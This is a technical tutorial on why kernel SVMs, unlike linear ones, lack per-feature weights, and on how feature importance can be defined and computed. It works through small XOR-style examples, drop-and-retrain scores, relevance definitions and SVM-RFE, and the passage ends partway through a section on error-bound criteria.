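# Feature Importance in Support Vector Machines and Other Kernel Methods

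## How a support vector machine decides and why a kernel hides its feature weights

A support vector machine (SVM) is a machine-learning method that learns from cases of known class to sort new cases into two classes. Each case is a list of features, which are input variables such as a patient's age or the activity of one gene. Feature importance scores rate how much each feature matters to a trained model, in one of several senses of "matters". Analysts use the scores to decide which measurements are worth collecting, or to find out whether a model relies on a feature it should not.

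A linear SVM has one weight per feature, and a ranking can start from those weights. Many SVMs instead use a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two cases, and classify a new case by comparing it with stored training cases. These SVMs learn weights for the training cases, not for features such as age or a gene.

### The margin and the linear machine

Write each training case as a vector xᵢ of p feature values with a label yᵢ, either +1 or −1. A linear machine computes

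f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ + b

and predicts the class from the sign of f(x), the decision function. The points where f(x) = 0 form the boundary: a line for two features, a hyperplane for more.

If one hyperplane separates the two classes, many others do too. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, built their classifier on the hyperplane with the largest margin, an idea that dates from 1965. The margin is the empty strip between the classes. When w and b are scaled so that the nearest cases on either side have f(x) = +1 and f(x) = −1, the strip is 2/‖w‖ wide, so the hyperplane with the largest margin is the one with the shortest weight vector.

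Real data rarely leave an empty strip, and the 1995 paper extended the method to classes that overlap. In the standard form, which Tamura, Takano and Miyashiro (2022), in *Feature subset selection for kernel SVM classification via mixed-integer optimization*, set out in full, training minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here ξᵢ measures how far case i falls short of its side of the margin, and the user-chosen constant C sets the penalty for falling short. According to *Support Vector Machines*, the user guide of the Python library scikit-learn, a low C gives a smooth boundary, while a high C pushes the machine to classify every training case correctly. A hard margin is the limit in which no case may fall short.

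Solvers often work on an equivalent problem, the dual form, which has one unknown αᵢ for each training case in place of one unknown for each feature. The dual maximises

Σᵢ αᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σₕ αᵢαₕyᵢyₕ (xᵢ·xₕ), subject to Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0 and 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C.

Its solution returns the weight vector as

w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ.

Cases that lie strictly outside the margin on their own side get αᵢ = 0 and drop out of the sum. The rest are the support vectors, which can be few. Cortes and Vapnik mention a real problem in which the ratio of support vectors to training cases was as low as 0.03.

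In the linear machine, the case weights αᵢ combine into feature weights, since wⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢⱼ is a single number for feature j. Burges's 1998 tutorial gives a small example with four cases at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). Their labels are +, −, − and +, which match the sign of the first feature. The solution is w = (1, 0) and b = 0, which puts all the weight on feature 1. The αᵢ are not unique, because setting all four to 0.25 gives the same w as setting them to 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0.

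If the same four corners are instead labeled y = x₁x₂, so that a point is positive when its two features agree in sign, no line separates the classes. The two positive corners are opposite each other, so their values of f add up to 2b, and so do those of the two negative corners. Separating the classes would therefore require b to be both positive and negative. With a soft margin, the total shortfall is always at least 4, because Σᵢ yᵢf(xᵢ) = 0 for every w and b, and w = (0, 0) reaches that minimum with the smallest possible ‖w‖. The linear machine therefore gives both features a weight of zero, although together they determine the label.

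### A kernel moves the weights onto other quantities

The dual form uses the training cases only through their inner products xᵢ·xₕ. As Cortes and Vapnik recount, Boser, Guyon and Vapnik had exploited this in 1992 by putting a nonlinear function of two cases where the inner product stood. The decision function becomes

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢk(xᵢ, x) + b.

The function k is a kernel if it equals an inner product in some other space, here called the kernel space. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel methods in machine learning*, write this condition as k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′), where φ maps each case into the kernel space. The machine is still linear in that space and has a weight vector, w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢφ(xᵢ), but the weights now apply to the coordinates of φ(x) instead of the original features.

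For two features and the kernel k(x, x′) = (x·x′)², the list is short enough to write down. Squaring the inner product gives

(x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′)² = x₁²x₁′² + 2x₁x₂x₁′x₂′ + x₂²x₂′²,

which is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′) for the map that Burges uses as an example:

φ(x) = (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²).

The three weights of this machine belong to the square of feature 1, the product of both features and the square of feature 2, so neither x₁ nor x₂ has its own weight. On the four corners with y = x₁x₂, the maximum-margin solution is w = (0, 1/√2, 0) with b = 0, which gives f(x) = x₁x₂ exactly. The kernel machine solves the problem that the linear one could not, but its only non-zero weight is on the product, to which both features contribute equally. To score x₁ alone, one must first decide how to divide that weight between the two features.

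A slightly larger kernel, (x·x′ + 1)², adds a constant and the original features as coordinates. Feature 1 then appears in three coordinates: alone, squared and multiplied by feature 2. The number of coordinates grows quickly with more features and higher degrees. For images of 16 by 16 pixels and the degree-4 kernel (x·x′)⁴, Burges counts 183,181,376 coordinates.

Even a short list is less solid than it looks, because different maps can produce the same kernel. Burges points out that (x·x′)² also arises from

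φ(x) = (x₁² − x₂², 2x₁x₂, x₁² + x₂²)/√2.

A machine with f(x) = x₁² has weights (1, 0, 0) in the first map and (1/√2, 0, 1/√2) in the second. Its predictions are the same in both maps for every input, but the second map has nonzero weights on two coordinates that both involve x₂, a feature with no effect on f.

### Why the RBF kernel has no list of weights

The most common nonlinear choice takes the problem further. The Gaussian or radial basis function (RBF) kernel is

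k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²).

The kernel equals 1 when the two cases are identical and falls towards zero as they move apart. The constant γ sets how fast it falls. With a large γ, a support vector influences only the cases close to it.

*The Kernel Trick for Nonlinear Factor Modeling* (2021) spells out the map behind this kernel. Expanding the square in the exponent and then the exponential function gives

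exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²) = exp(−γ‖x‖²) · exp(−γ‖x′‖²) · Σⱼ (2γ)ʲ(x·x′)ʲ / j!, with j running from 0 to infinity.

Each term of the sum is a polynomial kernel of degree j, and there is one for every degree. With a single feature and γ = 0.5 the map is

φ(x) = exp(−x²/2) · (1, x, x²/√2, x³/√6, x⁴/√24, …).

With several features, the coordinates include every product of powers of the features, such as x₁³x₂ and x₁x₂²x₃⁵. Each feature appears in infinitely many coordinates, nearly always multiplied by other features, and the common factor that multiplies every coordinate contains all the features.

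No feature map for the Gaussian kernel can have a finite number of dimensions. Hofmann and colleagues show that this kernel is strictly positive definite, which means that it maps any set of distinct cases to linearly independent vectors. A space of D dimensions can hold at most D independent vectors, but D + 1 distinct cases would produce D + 1 of them, so no finite D is enough. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) states the general result that any strictly positive definite kernel on an infinite set of inputs needs an infinite-dimensional space.

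Two methods partly avoid this problem, but neither restores feature weights. One, used in *Explicit Approximations of the Gaussian Kernel* (2011), cuts the series off at some degree. This gives a finite map with an error bound, but the kernel is then only approximate and the coordinates are still products of powers. The other, from *An Exact Finite-dimensional Explicit Feature Map for Kernel Functions* (2024), relies on the observation that one of the two inputs to the kernel is always a training case in a working algorithm. Under that restriction, an exact map exists that needs at most n coordinates for n training cases. But each coordinate is a blend of the similarities between x and the training cases, so its weight again concerns cases rather than features.

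scikit-learn reflects this algebra by providing feature weights only for the linear kernel. *SVC*, the reference page for the library's main SVM classifier, lists these weights as the attribute `coef_` and gives the RBF as the default kernel. For other kernels, the user gets the support vectors, the products αᵢyᵢ and b, which are all the decision function needs. In January 2020, a user asked on the library's mailing list how to extract a weight for each feature from an RBF machine. When one reply suggested `coef_`, the user objected that the documentation restricts it to the linear kernel. Mueller (2020), in *ask a question about weights for features in svc with rbf kernel*, confirmed the restriction: "There is no coef_ for kernel SVMs."

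### Example A: two features that matter only together

Kernel machines can rarely be solved exactly. Burges notes that an exact solution is possible only when there are very few training cases, or when it is clear beforehand which cases will be support vectors, sometimes because of symmetry. The four corners meet both conditions.

Example A has the training cases (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the label y = x₁x₂, an RBF kernel with γ = 0.5 and a hard margin. Two corners that differ in one feature are at squared distance 4, so their similarity is e⁻² ≈ 0.135. Opposite corners are at squared distance 8, with similarity e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018. All four corners play the same role in the problem, which suggests a common value a for the four αᵢ and b = 0. At any corner, the case itself then contributes a, the two neighbours have the other label and take away a·e⁻² each, and the opposite corner adds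 a·e⁻⁴. Placing every corner exactly on the edge of the margin requires

a(1 − 2e⁻² + e⁻⁴) = a(1 − e⁻²)² = 1, hence a = 1/(1 − e⁻²)² ≈ 1.34.

The values are all positive, so all four cases are support vectors. The values also satisfy Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0, and every case lies on the margin. Together these conditions make the solution optimal, and strict positive definiteness makes it unique.

The decision function has a compact form because the RBF kernel splits into one factor for each feature, exp(−(x₁ − x₁′)²/2) times exp(−(x₂ − x₂′)²/2), and the label splits in the same way. The sum over four corners becomes a product of two sums over ±1:

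**f_A(x₁, x₂) = a·g(x₁)·g(x₂), with a ≈ 1.34 and b = 0,**

**g(t) = exp(−(t − 1)²/2) − exp(−(t + 1)²/2).**

The function g is zero at t = 0 and otherwise has the same sign as t. It equals 1 − e⁻² ≈ 0.865 at t = 1, peaks at about 0.89 near t = 1.2 and then falls back towards zero. At the four corners, f_A equals the label. Elsewhere it has the same sign as x₁x₂, so the machine has recovered the rule on the whole plane, although f_A approaches zero far from the data.

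These settings are close to scikit-learn's defaults. The default γ is 1 divided by the product of the number of features and the variance of the data, which here is 1/(2 × 1) = 0.5. Replacing the hard margin with the default C of 1 would cap the four αᵢ at 1 and shrink f_A by a quarter without moving the boundary. Any C of 1.34 or more gives the hard-margin solution.

Example A also illustrates Burges's remark that in general no input vector corresponds to w. If the image of some case z in the kernel space pointed along w, f_A would be a multiple of k(z, x) and so would have the same sign everywhere. But f_A is positive in two quadrants and negative in the other two, so there is no "typical positive case" whose feature values could replace the missing weights.

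### Example B: the same problem with a copied feature

Example B adds a third feature x₃ that always equals x₁, as when a data set contains the same quantity under two names. The training cases are (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, −1). The label is still x₁x₂, which equals x₃x₂ on these cases. The kernel, γ = 0.5 and the hard margin are unchanged.

A change in x₂ still moves a case by a squared distance of 4. A change in x₁ now drags x₃ along and moves it by 8, and a change in all three moves it by 12. With a common value c for the αᵢ, the margin condition reads

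c(1 − e⁻² − e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = c(1 − e⁻²)(1 − e⁻⁴) = 1, hence c ≈ 1.18.

The factor for x₂ is the same g as before, while x₁ and x₃ share a factor:

**f_B(x₁, x₂, x₃) = c·g(x₂)·h(x₁, x₃), with c ≈ 1.18 and b = 0,**

**h(x₁, x₃) = exp(−[(x₁ − 1)² + (x₃ − 1)²]/2) − exp(−[(x₁ + 1)² + (x₃ + 1)²]/2).**

Again f_B equals the label at every training case. Swapping x₁ and x₃ leaves h unchanged, and the sign of h is the sign of x₁ + x₃, so the machine treats the original and the copy equally. The training data give no basis for distinguishing them. The formula also returns a value for inputs such as (1, 1, −1), where the original and the copy disagree, even though no such case can occur.

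### Every feature has an equal say in the distance

The factorisation that solved both examples holds for any number of features:

exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²) = exp(−γ(x₁ − x₁′)²) × … × exp(−γ(xₚ − xₚ′)²).

All the factors share a single γ. To select features, Tamura and colleagues add a binary switch zⱼ to each factor, making it exp(−γzⱼ(xⱼ − xⱼ′)²). When zⱼ = 0, the factor equals 1 and feature j has no effect on the kernel. In an ordinary RBF kernel, every zⱼ is fixed at 1. Training adjusts the αᵢ and b, but neither can remove a feature from the distance.

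A noise feature added to example A shows the consequence. Let x₃ take the values ±1 independently of everything else, so that the training set consists of the eight corners of a cube, still with y = x₁x₂. The hard-margin solution is

f(x) = f_A(x₁, x₂) · u(x₃)/u(1), with u(t) = exp(−(t − 1)²/2) + exp(−(t + 1)²/2).

The extra factor is 1 on the training cases and is never negative, so x₃ cannot change a predicted class, but it does change the decision function. The value of f is about 7% larger at x₃ = 0 than at x₃ = 1, and at x₃ = 3 it has fallen to about 12% of that value.

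The noise feature does not harm predictions with eight noiseless cases, but many noise features do when the sample is limited. For a standardised feature (one rescaled to variance 1), the squared difference between two unrelated cases averages 2. If only four of 100 independent features matter, those four contribute about 8 of an average squared distance of 200, so cases that agree on all four are barely closer than unrelated ones. In *KNIFE*, Allen (2009) tested the effect of noise features on simulated data in which one class surrounds the other and four features define both. Allen trained SVMs on 100 cases and tested them on 1,000, running ten simulations for each noise feature added. The SVMs did well with the four true features alone, but their error rose sharply as noise features were added. Allen used a degree-2 polynomial kernel and attributed the errors to all features having equal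 weight in the kernel matrix, an explanation that also applies to the RBF kernel. Allen's remedy was to give each feature a learned weight inside the kernel.

How much each feature contributes to the distance also depends on its units. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its squared differences by a million, so it then outweighs the other features. scikit-learn's guide therefore strongly recommends scaling the data first. However, scaling does not correct for duplicated features. In example B, the quantity behind x₁ and x₃ enters the distance twice, which on the training data has the same effect as doubling γ for x₁ alone.

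## What "importance" can mean

An RBF kernel machine has no list of feature weights, so features have to be ranked by some other quantity. Several quantities are called importance, and a feature can score high on one and zero on another. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, quote a 2022 paper by Hama, Mase and Owen: "there is no ground truth for variable importance."

Verdinelli and Wasserman distinguish three kinds of importance that a score can describe. Algorithmic importance concerns a fitted model, such as how much a person's age affected the predicted value. Population importance concerns the process that produced the data, such as how much age matters in general for predicting the outcome. Causal importance concerns the effect of changing a feature, such as how Mary's outcome would have differed had she been five years younger.

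### Five quantities that share the name

The simplest quantity is the change in a model's output when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. It describes the model alone and needs no labels. In example A, flipping x₁ from 1 to −1 at (1, 1) takes f_A from 1 to −1, a change of 2, and flipping x₂ does the same. In example B, flipping x₂ also changes f_B by 2. But flipping x₁ while its copy x₃ stays at 1 gives h(−1, 1) = e⁻² − e⁻² = 0, so f_B moves only from 1 to 0. x₁ and x₃ each score half as much as x₂, and the calculation relies on an input, (−1, 1, 1), that cannot occur.

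A related measure is how much a trained model's error rises when a feature's values stop carrying information. Shuffling those values among the cases is the usual way to measure this, and the result is called permutation importance. This score also describes the model, but it needs labeled cases to measure the error. According to scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, it reflects how much a feature matters to a particular model, not the feature's intrinsic predictive value.

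One can also remove the feature from the data, train a new model and compare the errors. The result describes the data, though it depends on the learning method. *Permutation Importance*, a documentation page for the Python library ELI5, likewise notes that retraining shows what may be important within a dataset, not within a particular trained model.

Statistical association between a feature and the target also describes the data and requires no model, but it comes in more than one version. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) give the example of a doctor who has measured several biomarkers. The doctor may want to know which biomarkers are associated with a disease on their own, whether one of them is still needed once all the others are available, or whether some chosen group could replace it. Ewald and colleagues point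 out that no single score can answer more than one of these questions. *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on a software package for importance scores, describes error-based scores as measures of predictive importance under a particular way of removing the feature, so they are not a substitute for measures of association either.

Finally, a feature's causal effect is how much the target would change if someone set the feature to a new value. This effect is a property of the world, and the four training cases in example A are compatible with a large effect or none. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that most methods that divide a prediction among its features compute associations. Interpreting their results causally requires further assumptions that researchers rarely state.

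A feature can be important to a model's output without being a cause of the outcome the model predicts. In *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, Watson (2022) imagines an algorithm that diagnoses a patient with a rare disease although he has no symptoms. If lowering the heart rate in the patient's record changes the diagnosis, then heart rate explains the algorithm's output. But heart rate may be only a proxy for some unmeasured biological mechanism, even if the algorithm is always right. Watson argues that someone who suspects the algorithm of discrimination should study the model, while a doctor looking for the mechanism of the disease should study the underlying system.

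The choice also affects rankings on ordinary data. Ewald and colleagues describe a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) trained to predict daily bike rentals from 12 features over 731 days. Permutation and retraining both rank temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since records began among the top six features, but in different orders.

### One case or all cases, with a sign or without

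Pal, Ranzato and colleagues, in *Abstract Interpretation-based Feature Importance for Support Vector Machines*, classify importance scores in three ways. Scores are either global, covering the whole input space, or local, covering one prediction. They are either model-agnostic, needing only inputs and outputs and so working for an RBF machine as well as for a random forest, or model-specific, relying on internal quantities such as the support vectors and their αᵢ. Finally, they are either error-based, comparing predictions with true labels, or output-based, measuring only how much the prediction changes.

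A feature's importance can differ depending on whether it is measured by error or by output. For example, the noise feature added to example A in the previous section has an accuracy-based score of zero because it never changes a predicted class, but its output-based score can be positive because it changes the decision function.

Some scores also have a sign, which shows whether a feature raises or lowers the output. Signs are informative for single cases but can cancel in an average. In example A, changing x₁ from −1 to 1 raises f_A by 2 when x₂ = 1 and lowers it by 2 when x₂ = −1, so the average signed effect is 0, while the average size is 2. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) make the same point in *Null importance* with the function f = x₁x₂, where the features are independent and have mean zero. The average output is zero at every value of x₁, so a plot of that average is flat even though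 f depends on x₁ whenever x₂ ≠ 0.

### Dropping a feature and retraining

The drop-and-retrain score, also known as leave-one-covariate-out or LOCO, is

importance of feature j = error of the model retrained without j − error of the full model.

Verdinelli and Wasserman show that, with squared error and the best possible models, leaving out feature j increases the expected error by σ²(R² − R²₋ⱼ), where σ² is the variance of the target and R² and R²₋ⱼ are the shares of that variance that the models explain with and without feature j. They prefer this measure to more elaborate scores partly because its meaning is clear.

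In example A, the full machine classifies all four cases correctly. Without x₁, each value of x₂ (1 and −1) appears twice in the training set, once with each label, so no function of x₂ can get more than half of the cases right. A hard margin is impossible, and a soft-margin machine produces a constant output, which is right for two of the four cases. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, and by symmetry dropping x₂ instead lowers it by the same amount.

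These scores cannot be added to get the importance of the pair. The two separate scores sum to 100 points, but dropping both features also leaves 50%, so the pair is worth only 50 points.

In example B, dropping the copy x₃ turns the problem back into example A, which the machine solves perfectly. Dropping x₁ instead also leaves example A, because x₃ has the same values as x₁. Neither removal lowers accuracy, so x₁ and x₃ each have a score of zero. Dropping x₂ leaves two pairs of identical cases with opposite labels, and accuracy falls to 50%. Dropping x₁ and x₃ together has the same effect, so their score as a group is 50 points.

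A feature that the other features can partly predict loses only part of its score. For a linear model, Verdinelli and Wasserman give the score as βⱼ², the squared coefficient, times the part of feature j's variance that the other features cannot predict. If two normally distributed features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, that part is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so each feature's score is 19% of what it would be with the same coefficient and independent features.

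Drop-and-retrain scores also depend on the learning method. The linear SVM in the previous section gave both features of example A a weight of zero, so it is right half the time with or without either one, and both scores are zero. Raskutti and colleagues describe the reverse case, where a limited method makes a superfluous feature look essential. Let x₁ be uniform between −1 and 1, let x₂ = x₁², and let the target equal x₂. A linear model predicts the target perfectly from x₂ but not at all from x₁, so dropping x₂ takes its R² from 1 to 0, while a method that can learn the square from x₁ would keep an R² of 1.

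With limited data, even a flexible method can fail to find the effect. Raskutti and colleagues ran simulations with 18 features, of which 12 were noise and six formed three pairs. In one setup, the target depended on whether the two members of each pair had the same sign, as in example A. In another, the members of each pair were near-copies and the target depended on their average. The researchers removed each feature in turn and retrained gradient-boosted trees, which build a prediction from many small decision trees. On the sign problem, the trees did not learn the interactions well enough for removing a feature to make a clear difference. On the near-copies, removing one feature worsened predictions so little that estimation error gave the noise features scores of similar size.

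### Strong and weak relevance

Machine-learning researchers met these difficulties decades ago when choosing which features to give a learning algorithm. *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) tested four existing definitions of relevance on a problem called Correlated XOR, which has five binary features. The label depends on whether X₁ and X₂ differ, X₄ is always the opposite of X₂, and X₅ of X₃. X₁ is therefore indispensable, X₂ and X₄ can replace each other, and X₃ and X₅ are useless.

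None of the four definitions recovered this pattern. Requiring a feature to be associated with the label on its own made all five irrelevant. Requiring it to change the joint probabilities of the label and the other features made all five relevant, because even the useless X₃ reveals the value of X₅. The two remaining definitions accepted only X₁. John and colleagues concluded that relevance needs two degrees:

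- Feature j is **strongly relevant** if, for some values that can occur, P(y | xⱼ, all other features) ≠ P(y | all other features).
- Feature j is **weakly relevant** if it is not strongly relevant but, for some subset S of the other features and some values that can occur, P(y | xⱼ, S) ≠ P(y | S).

A feature that meets neither condition is irrelevant.

In example A, the probability of a positive label is 1 given x₁ = x₂ = 1 but only 1/2 given x₂ = 1 alone, so x₁ is strongly relevant, and so is x₂. Example B is Correlated XOR with the useless pair removed and with x₃ as a copy of x₁ instead of an opposite. Here x₂ is strongly relevant, because x₁ and x₃ alone leave the probability at 1/2. Adding x₁ to x₂ and x₃ doesn't change the probability, so x₁ is not strongly relevant. But if S contains only x₂, adding x₁ moves the probability from 1/2 to 0 or 1, so x₁ is weakly relevant. The same argument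 applies to x₃.

| Feature | Change in f when it alone flips | Association with y on its own | Accuracy after dropping it and retraining | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: x₁ | 2 | none | 50% | strong |
| A: x₂ | 2 | none | 50% | strong |
| B: x₁ | 1 | none | 100% | weak |
| B: x₂ | 2 | none | 50% | strong |
| B: x₃ (copy of x₁) | 1 | none | 100% | weak |

Strong relevance and the drop-and-retrain score agree here. Ewald and colleagues prove that they must agree if both models are the best possible and the error is cross-entropy, which penalises wrong probabilities and not just wrong classes. The score is then zero exactly when the feature adds no information to the others. If the score uses accuracy instead, the two can disagree. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, describe a strongly relevant feature as one whose removal harms the best possible classifier,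 but they also keep the formula with probabilities. Suppose the only feature has two equally common values, and the chance of a positive label is 0.9 at one and 0.7 at the other. The feature is strongly relevant by the formula, but the best classifier predicts "positive" for both values and is right 80% of the time with or without the feature.

A feature's relevance also differs from its usefulness to a given algorithm. In an example from Kohavi and John, the label is positive when X₃ is true or when X₁ and X₂ are both true, so all three features are strongly relevant. But if the algorithm can only learn rules that join conditions with "and", its best rule uses X₃ alone and is right in 87.5% of cases. Adding another feature to that rule makes it less accurate. Conversely, a feature that always equals 1 is irrelevant under every definition, yet it may be necessary for a linear classifier without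 a constant term.

### Interaction, redundancy and accident

Any score that tests features one at a time will miss features that predict the target only in combination. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a feature should have non-zero importance only if it is associated with the target on its own. The proposal addresses suppressors, which are unrelated to the target but help a model cancel noise in other features. In example A, however, the rule would require a score of zero for both features, although together they determine the label.

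Searching for a good set of features has the same problem. John and colleagues trained decision trees on five binary features and five random ones, with a label that depended on whether the number of ones among the first five was odd or even. Each of those five features helps only when the other four are present. The trees were wrong half the time. Removing features one by one from the full set reduced the error to zero, but adding them one by one to an empty set gave no significant improvement.

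When interaction and redundancy occur together, both simple tests can fail on the same feature. In example B, x₁ alone has no association with the label, and dropping it does not reduce performance. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) identifies this weakness in methods that remove one feature or test one alone, and proposes considering all subsets of features instead.

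Redundancy is common because ordinary data preparation creates it. John and colleagues mention a color with four values, coded as four yes-or-no features. Any three of them determine the fourth, so none is strongly relevant, even if color decides the label. Redundancy also allows different models to make the same predictions. In example B, a machine could use x₁ and x₂, x₃ and x₂, or all three without changing its predictions on any case that can occur. A score that describes the model would differ among these machines, while one that describes the data would not.

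A model may also use a feature only because of an accident in the sample. John and colleagues give the example of medical records that include social security numbers. An algorithm that looks for the smallest set of features that determines every training label will choose the social security number alone, since it is unique to each patient, and the resulting model will fail on new patients.

Example B can also arise by chance. Suppose x₃ is a coin toss, unrelated to x₁, that happens to equal x₁ in all four training cases. The chance of this is 1 in 16 for a single noise feature, but with 50 independent noise features, the chance that at least one matches x₁ is about 96%. Training produces f_B as before, and the machine relies on x₃ as much as on x₁. On new cases, x₃ agrees with x₁ only half the time. When they disagree, h = 0 and the machine has no basis for a decision. If it classifies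 those cases at random, its overall accuracy is 75%.

Dropping x₃ and retraining on the same four cases raises accuracy on new cases from 75% to 100%, so x₃'s score is −25 points. Dropping x₁ lowers accuracy to 50%, so its score is +25 points. If we instead measure error on the four training cases, the same retrained machines give both features a score of zero.

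## Ranking features by their effect on the margin

Testing each feature by removing it and retraining requires a new SVM for every feature. Eliminating 7,129 genes one at a time, with a retraining for every remaining gene at each step, would require training about 25 million SVMs. Guyon, Weston and colleagues (2002), in *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines*, proposed a score that requires only one SVM per step. The score estimates how much the SVM's training objective would change if a feature were removed.

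### Elimination in a linear machine

The method, recursive feature elimination (SVM-RFE), has four steps:

1. Train a linear SVM on the features that remain.
2. Score each feature j by its squared weight, wⱼ².
3. Remove the feature with the lowest score and put it at the front of the ranked list.
4. Repeat from step 1 until no features remain.

The feature removed last ranks first. To save time, an analyst can remove many features per step, but the method then ranks groups instead of single features.

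The squared weight comes from the training objective, which for a hard margin is J = ½‖w‖². Setting wⱼ to zero lowers J by ½wⱼ², so removing the feature with the smallest squared weight changes J least.

Retraining after each removal matters because redundant features share their weight. Guyon and colleagues give an example with five features, two of them copies of one feature and three of them copies of another that is equally useful. An SVM trained once on all five might give each copy of the first a weight of 1/4 and each copy of the second 1/6. The top two features are then both copies of the first, and the second is lost. With retraining, the weight of a removed copy passes to the remaining copies, and the last two features left are one copy of each.

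The first tests used two sets of gene-activity data. The baseline method scored each gene on its own, dividing the difference between the class means by the sum of the class standard deviations. The leukaemia task was to tell two types of the disease apart, with 38 samples for training and 34 for testing. The SVM classified all 34 test samples correctly with the best eight or 16 genes from RFE. Its best result with baseline genes was one error, using 64 genes, and it made five errors with all 7,129 genes. The baseline's own classifier also made no errors with 64 genes chosen by RFE, so the choice of genes mattered more than the choice of classifier. But the best SVM results with the two gene lists differed by only one patient, and Guyon and colleagues were 84% confident that RFE's genes gave fewer errors.

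The colon data contained 40 tumours and 22 normal samples, with 2,000 genes each. After an even split into training and test samples, the SVM made three errors with eight RFE genes, and the baseline method made six with 16 genes. Both methods ranked a smooth-muscle gene first. Normal samples contain more muscle than tumours do, so the classifications were partly based on tissue composition. When the researchers trained on all 62 samples, the top smooth-muscle gene fell to 41st under RFE but only to fifth under the baseline. The best leave-one-out accuracy, measured by training on all samples but one and testing on the one left out, was 100% for RFE and 90% for the baseline.

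*A Theoretical Characterization of Linear SVM-Based Feature Selection* proves that, with unlimited data, a linear SVM gives irrelevant features a weight of exactly zero, whether the margin is hard or soft. In that setting, a small weight is a good reason to distrust a feature, but it doesn't prove the feature is irrelevant. A linear SVM can also give zero weight to a strongly relevant feature. In example A, both features are strongly relevant and both get zero weight, so RFE cannot rank them.

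### The kernel version

For kernel machines, Guyon and colleagues return to the dual form of the objective,

J = ½αᵀHα − Σᵢ αᵢ, where Hᵢₕ = yᵢyₕk(xᵢ, xₕ),

which training minimises. To score feature j, they recompute the kernel matrix without that feature, call the result H₍₋ⱼ₎, and leave every αᵢ as it was:

**ΔJ(j) = ½αᵀHα − ½αᵀH₍₋ⱼ₎α.**

The method removes the feature with the smallest ΔJ, retrains the SVM, and repeats. With a linear kernel, αᵀHα equals ‖w‖², so ΔJ is ½wⱼ² and the ranking is the same as before. With an RBF kernel, removing feature j means setting its similarity factor to 1.

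In example A all four αᵢ equal a ≈ 1.34. Each case lies on the margin, so each row of H sums to 1/a, and ½αᵀHα = ½ · 4a² · (1/a) = 2a. Without x₁, every case coincides with a case of the opposite label, so the terms of αᵀH₍₋₁₎α cancel in pairs and sum to zero. Hence ΔJ = 2a ≈ 2.68 for x₁ and, by symmetry, for x₂. The kernel version gives equal and positive scores to two features that the linear version cannot detect.

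The same calculation works for example B and for example A with its added noise feature. The last column shows how much the training objective actually rises when the machine is retrained after the removal.

| Example and feature removed | ΔJ with αᵢ fixed | Rise in ½‖w‖² after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A: x₁ or x₂ | 2.68 | classes no longer separable |
| B: x₂ | 2.36 | classes no longer separable |
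| B: x₁ or its copy x₃ | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| A with noise: x₁ or x₂ | 4.71 | classes no longer separable |
| A with noise: the noise feature | −3.59 | −2.04 |

Holding the αᵢ fixed ignores how the machine would adjust to losing the feature. Retraining can only lower J from its value at the old αᵢ, and the minimum of J is the original training objective with its sign reversed. The true rise in the objective is therefore at least ΔJ, but it can be far larger. With a soft margin and C = 100, removing x₁ from example A and retraining leaves a total shortfall of 4, which adds a penalty of 400. The objective rises by about 397, while ΔJ is still 2.68. ΔJ measures the effect on the old solution, not whether the remaining features can make up for the lost one.

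The noise feature's negative score is informative, because removing the feature makes cases with the same x₁ and x₂ coincide and widens the margin from 0.65 to 0.86. Aksu, Miller and Kesidis, in *Margin-Based Feature Selection Techniques for Support Vector Machine Classification*, observed in experiments that ‖w‖² can rise when a feature is removed from a Gaussian kernel, and they warn that RFE may then rank features poorly. The ranking also depends on whether the software keeps the sign of the score. Rakotomamonjy (2003), in *Variable Selection Using SVM-based Criteria*, writes the RFE score as an absolute change. Adding a noise feature to example B, as in example A, gives a ΔJ of −3.16 for the noise and 0.49 for each copy. RFE then discards the noise first if it removes the feature with the smallest signed score, but discards a copy if it uses absolute scores.

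Guyon and colleagues tested the kernel version on a noisy variant of example A. The label depended on whether two features had the same sign, and the other 50 features were noise. With a degree-2 polynomial kernel, the method picked the right two features in 22 of 30 trials with 30 training cases, and in 28 of 30 with 40 cases. With 100 training cases, the test error was 3.5% using the top two features and 44% using all 52.

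On a similar problem, again with two relevant features among 52, Rakotomamonjy compared retraining for every candidate with keeping the αᵢ fixed, using a Gaussian kernel and 100 trials. With 30 training cases, the two features selected with fixed αᵢ gave a test error of 24%, against 33% with retraining. With 100 cases, retraining did better, with an error of 4.2% against 6.1%. Rakotomamonjy suspects that retraining overfits when cases are few but says this is far from clear.

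### Scores from error bounds, series and predictions

A wide margin is only an indirect sign of good predictions, because its width depends on how far the data spread in the kernel space. Weston, Mukherjee and colleagues, in *Feature Selection for SVMs*, therefore selected features by a bound on the error itself. If the classes are separable with margin M, here the distance from the boundary to the nearest case, and all training cases lie within a sphere of radius R in the kernel space, then for n training cases

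expected error ≤ (1/n) · E[R²/M²] = (1/n) · E[R²‖w‖²].

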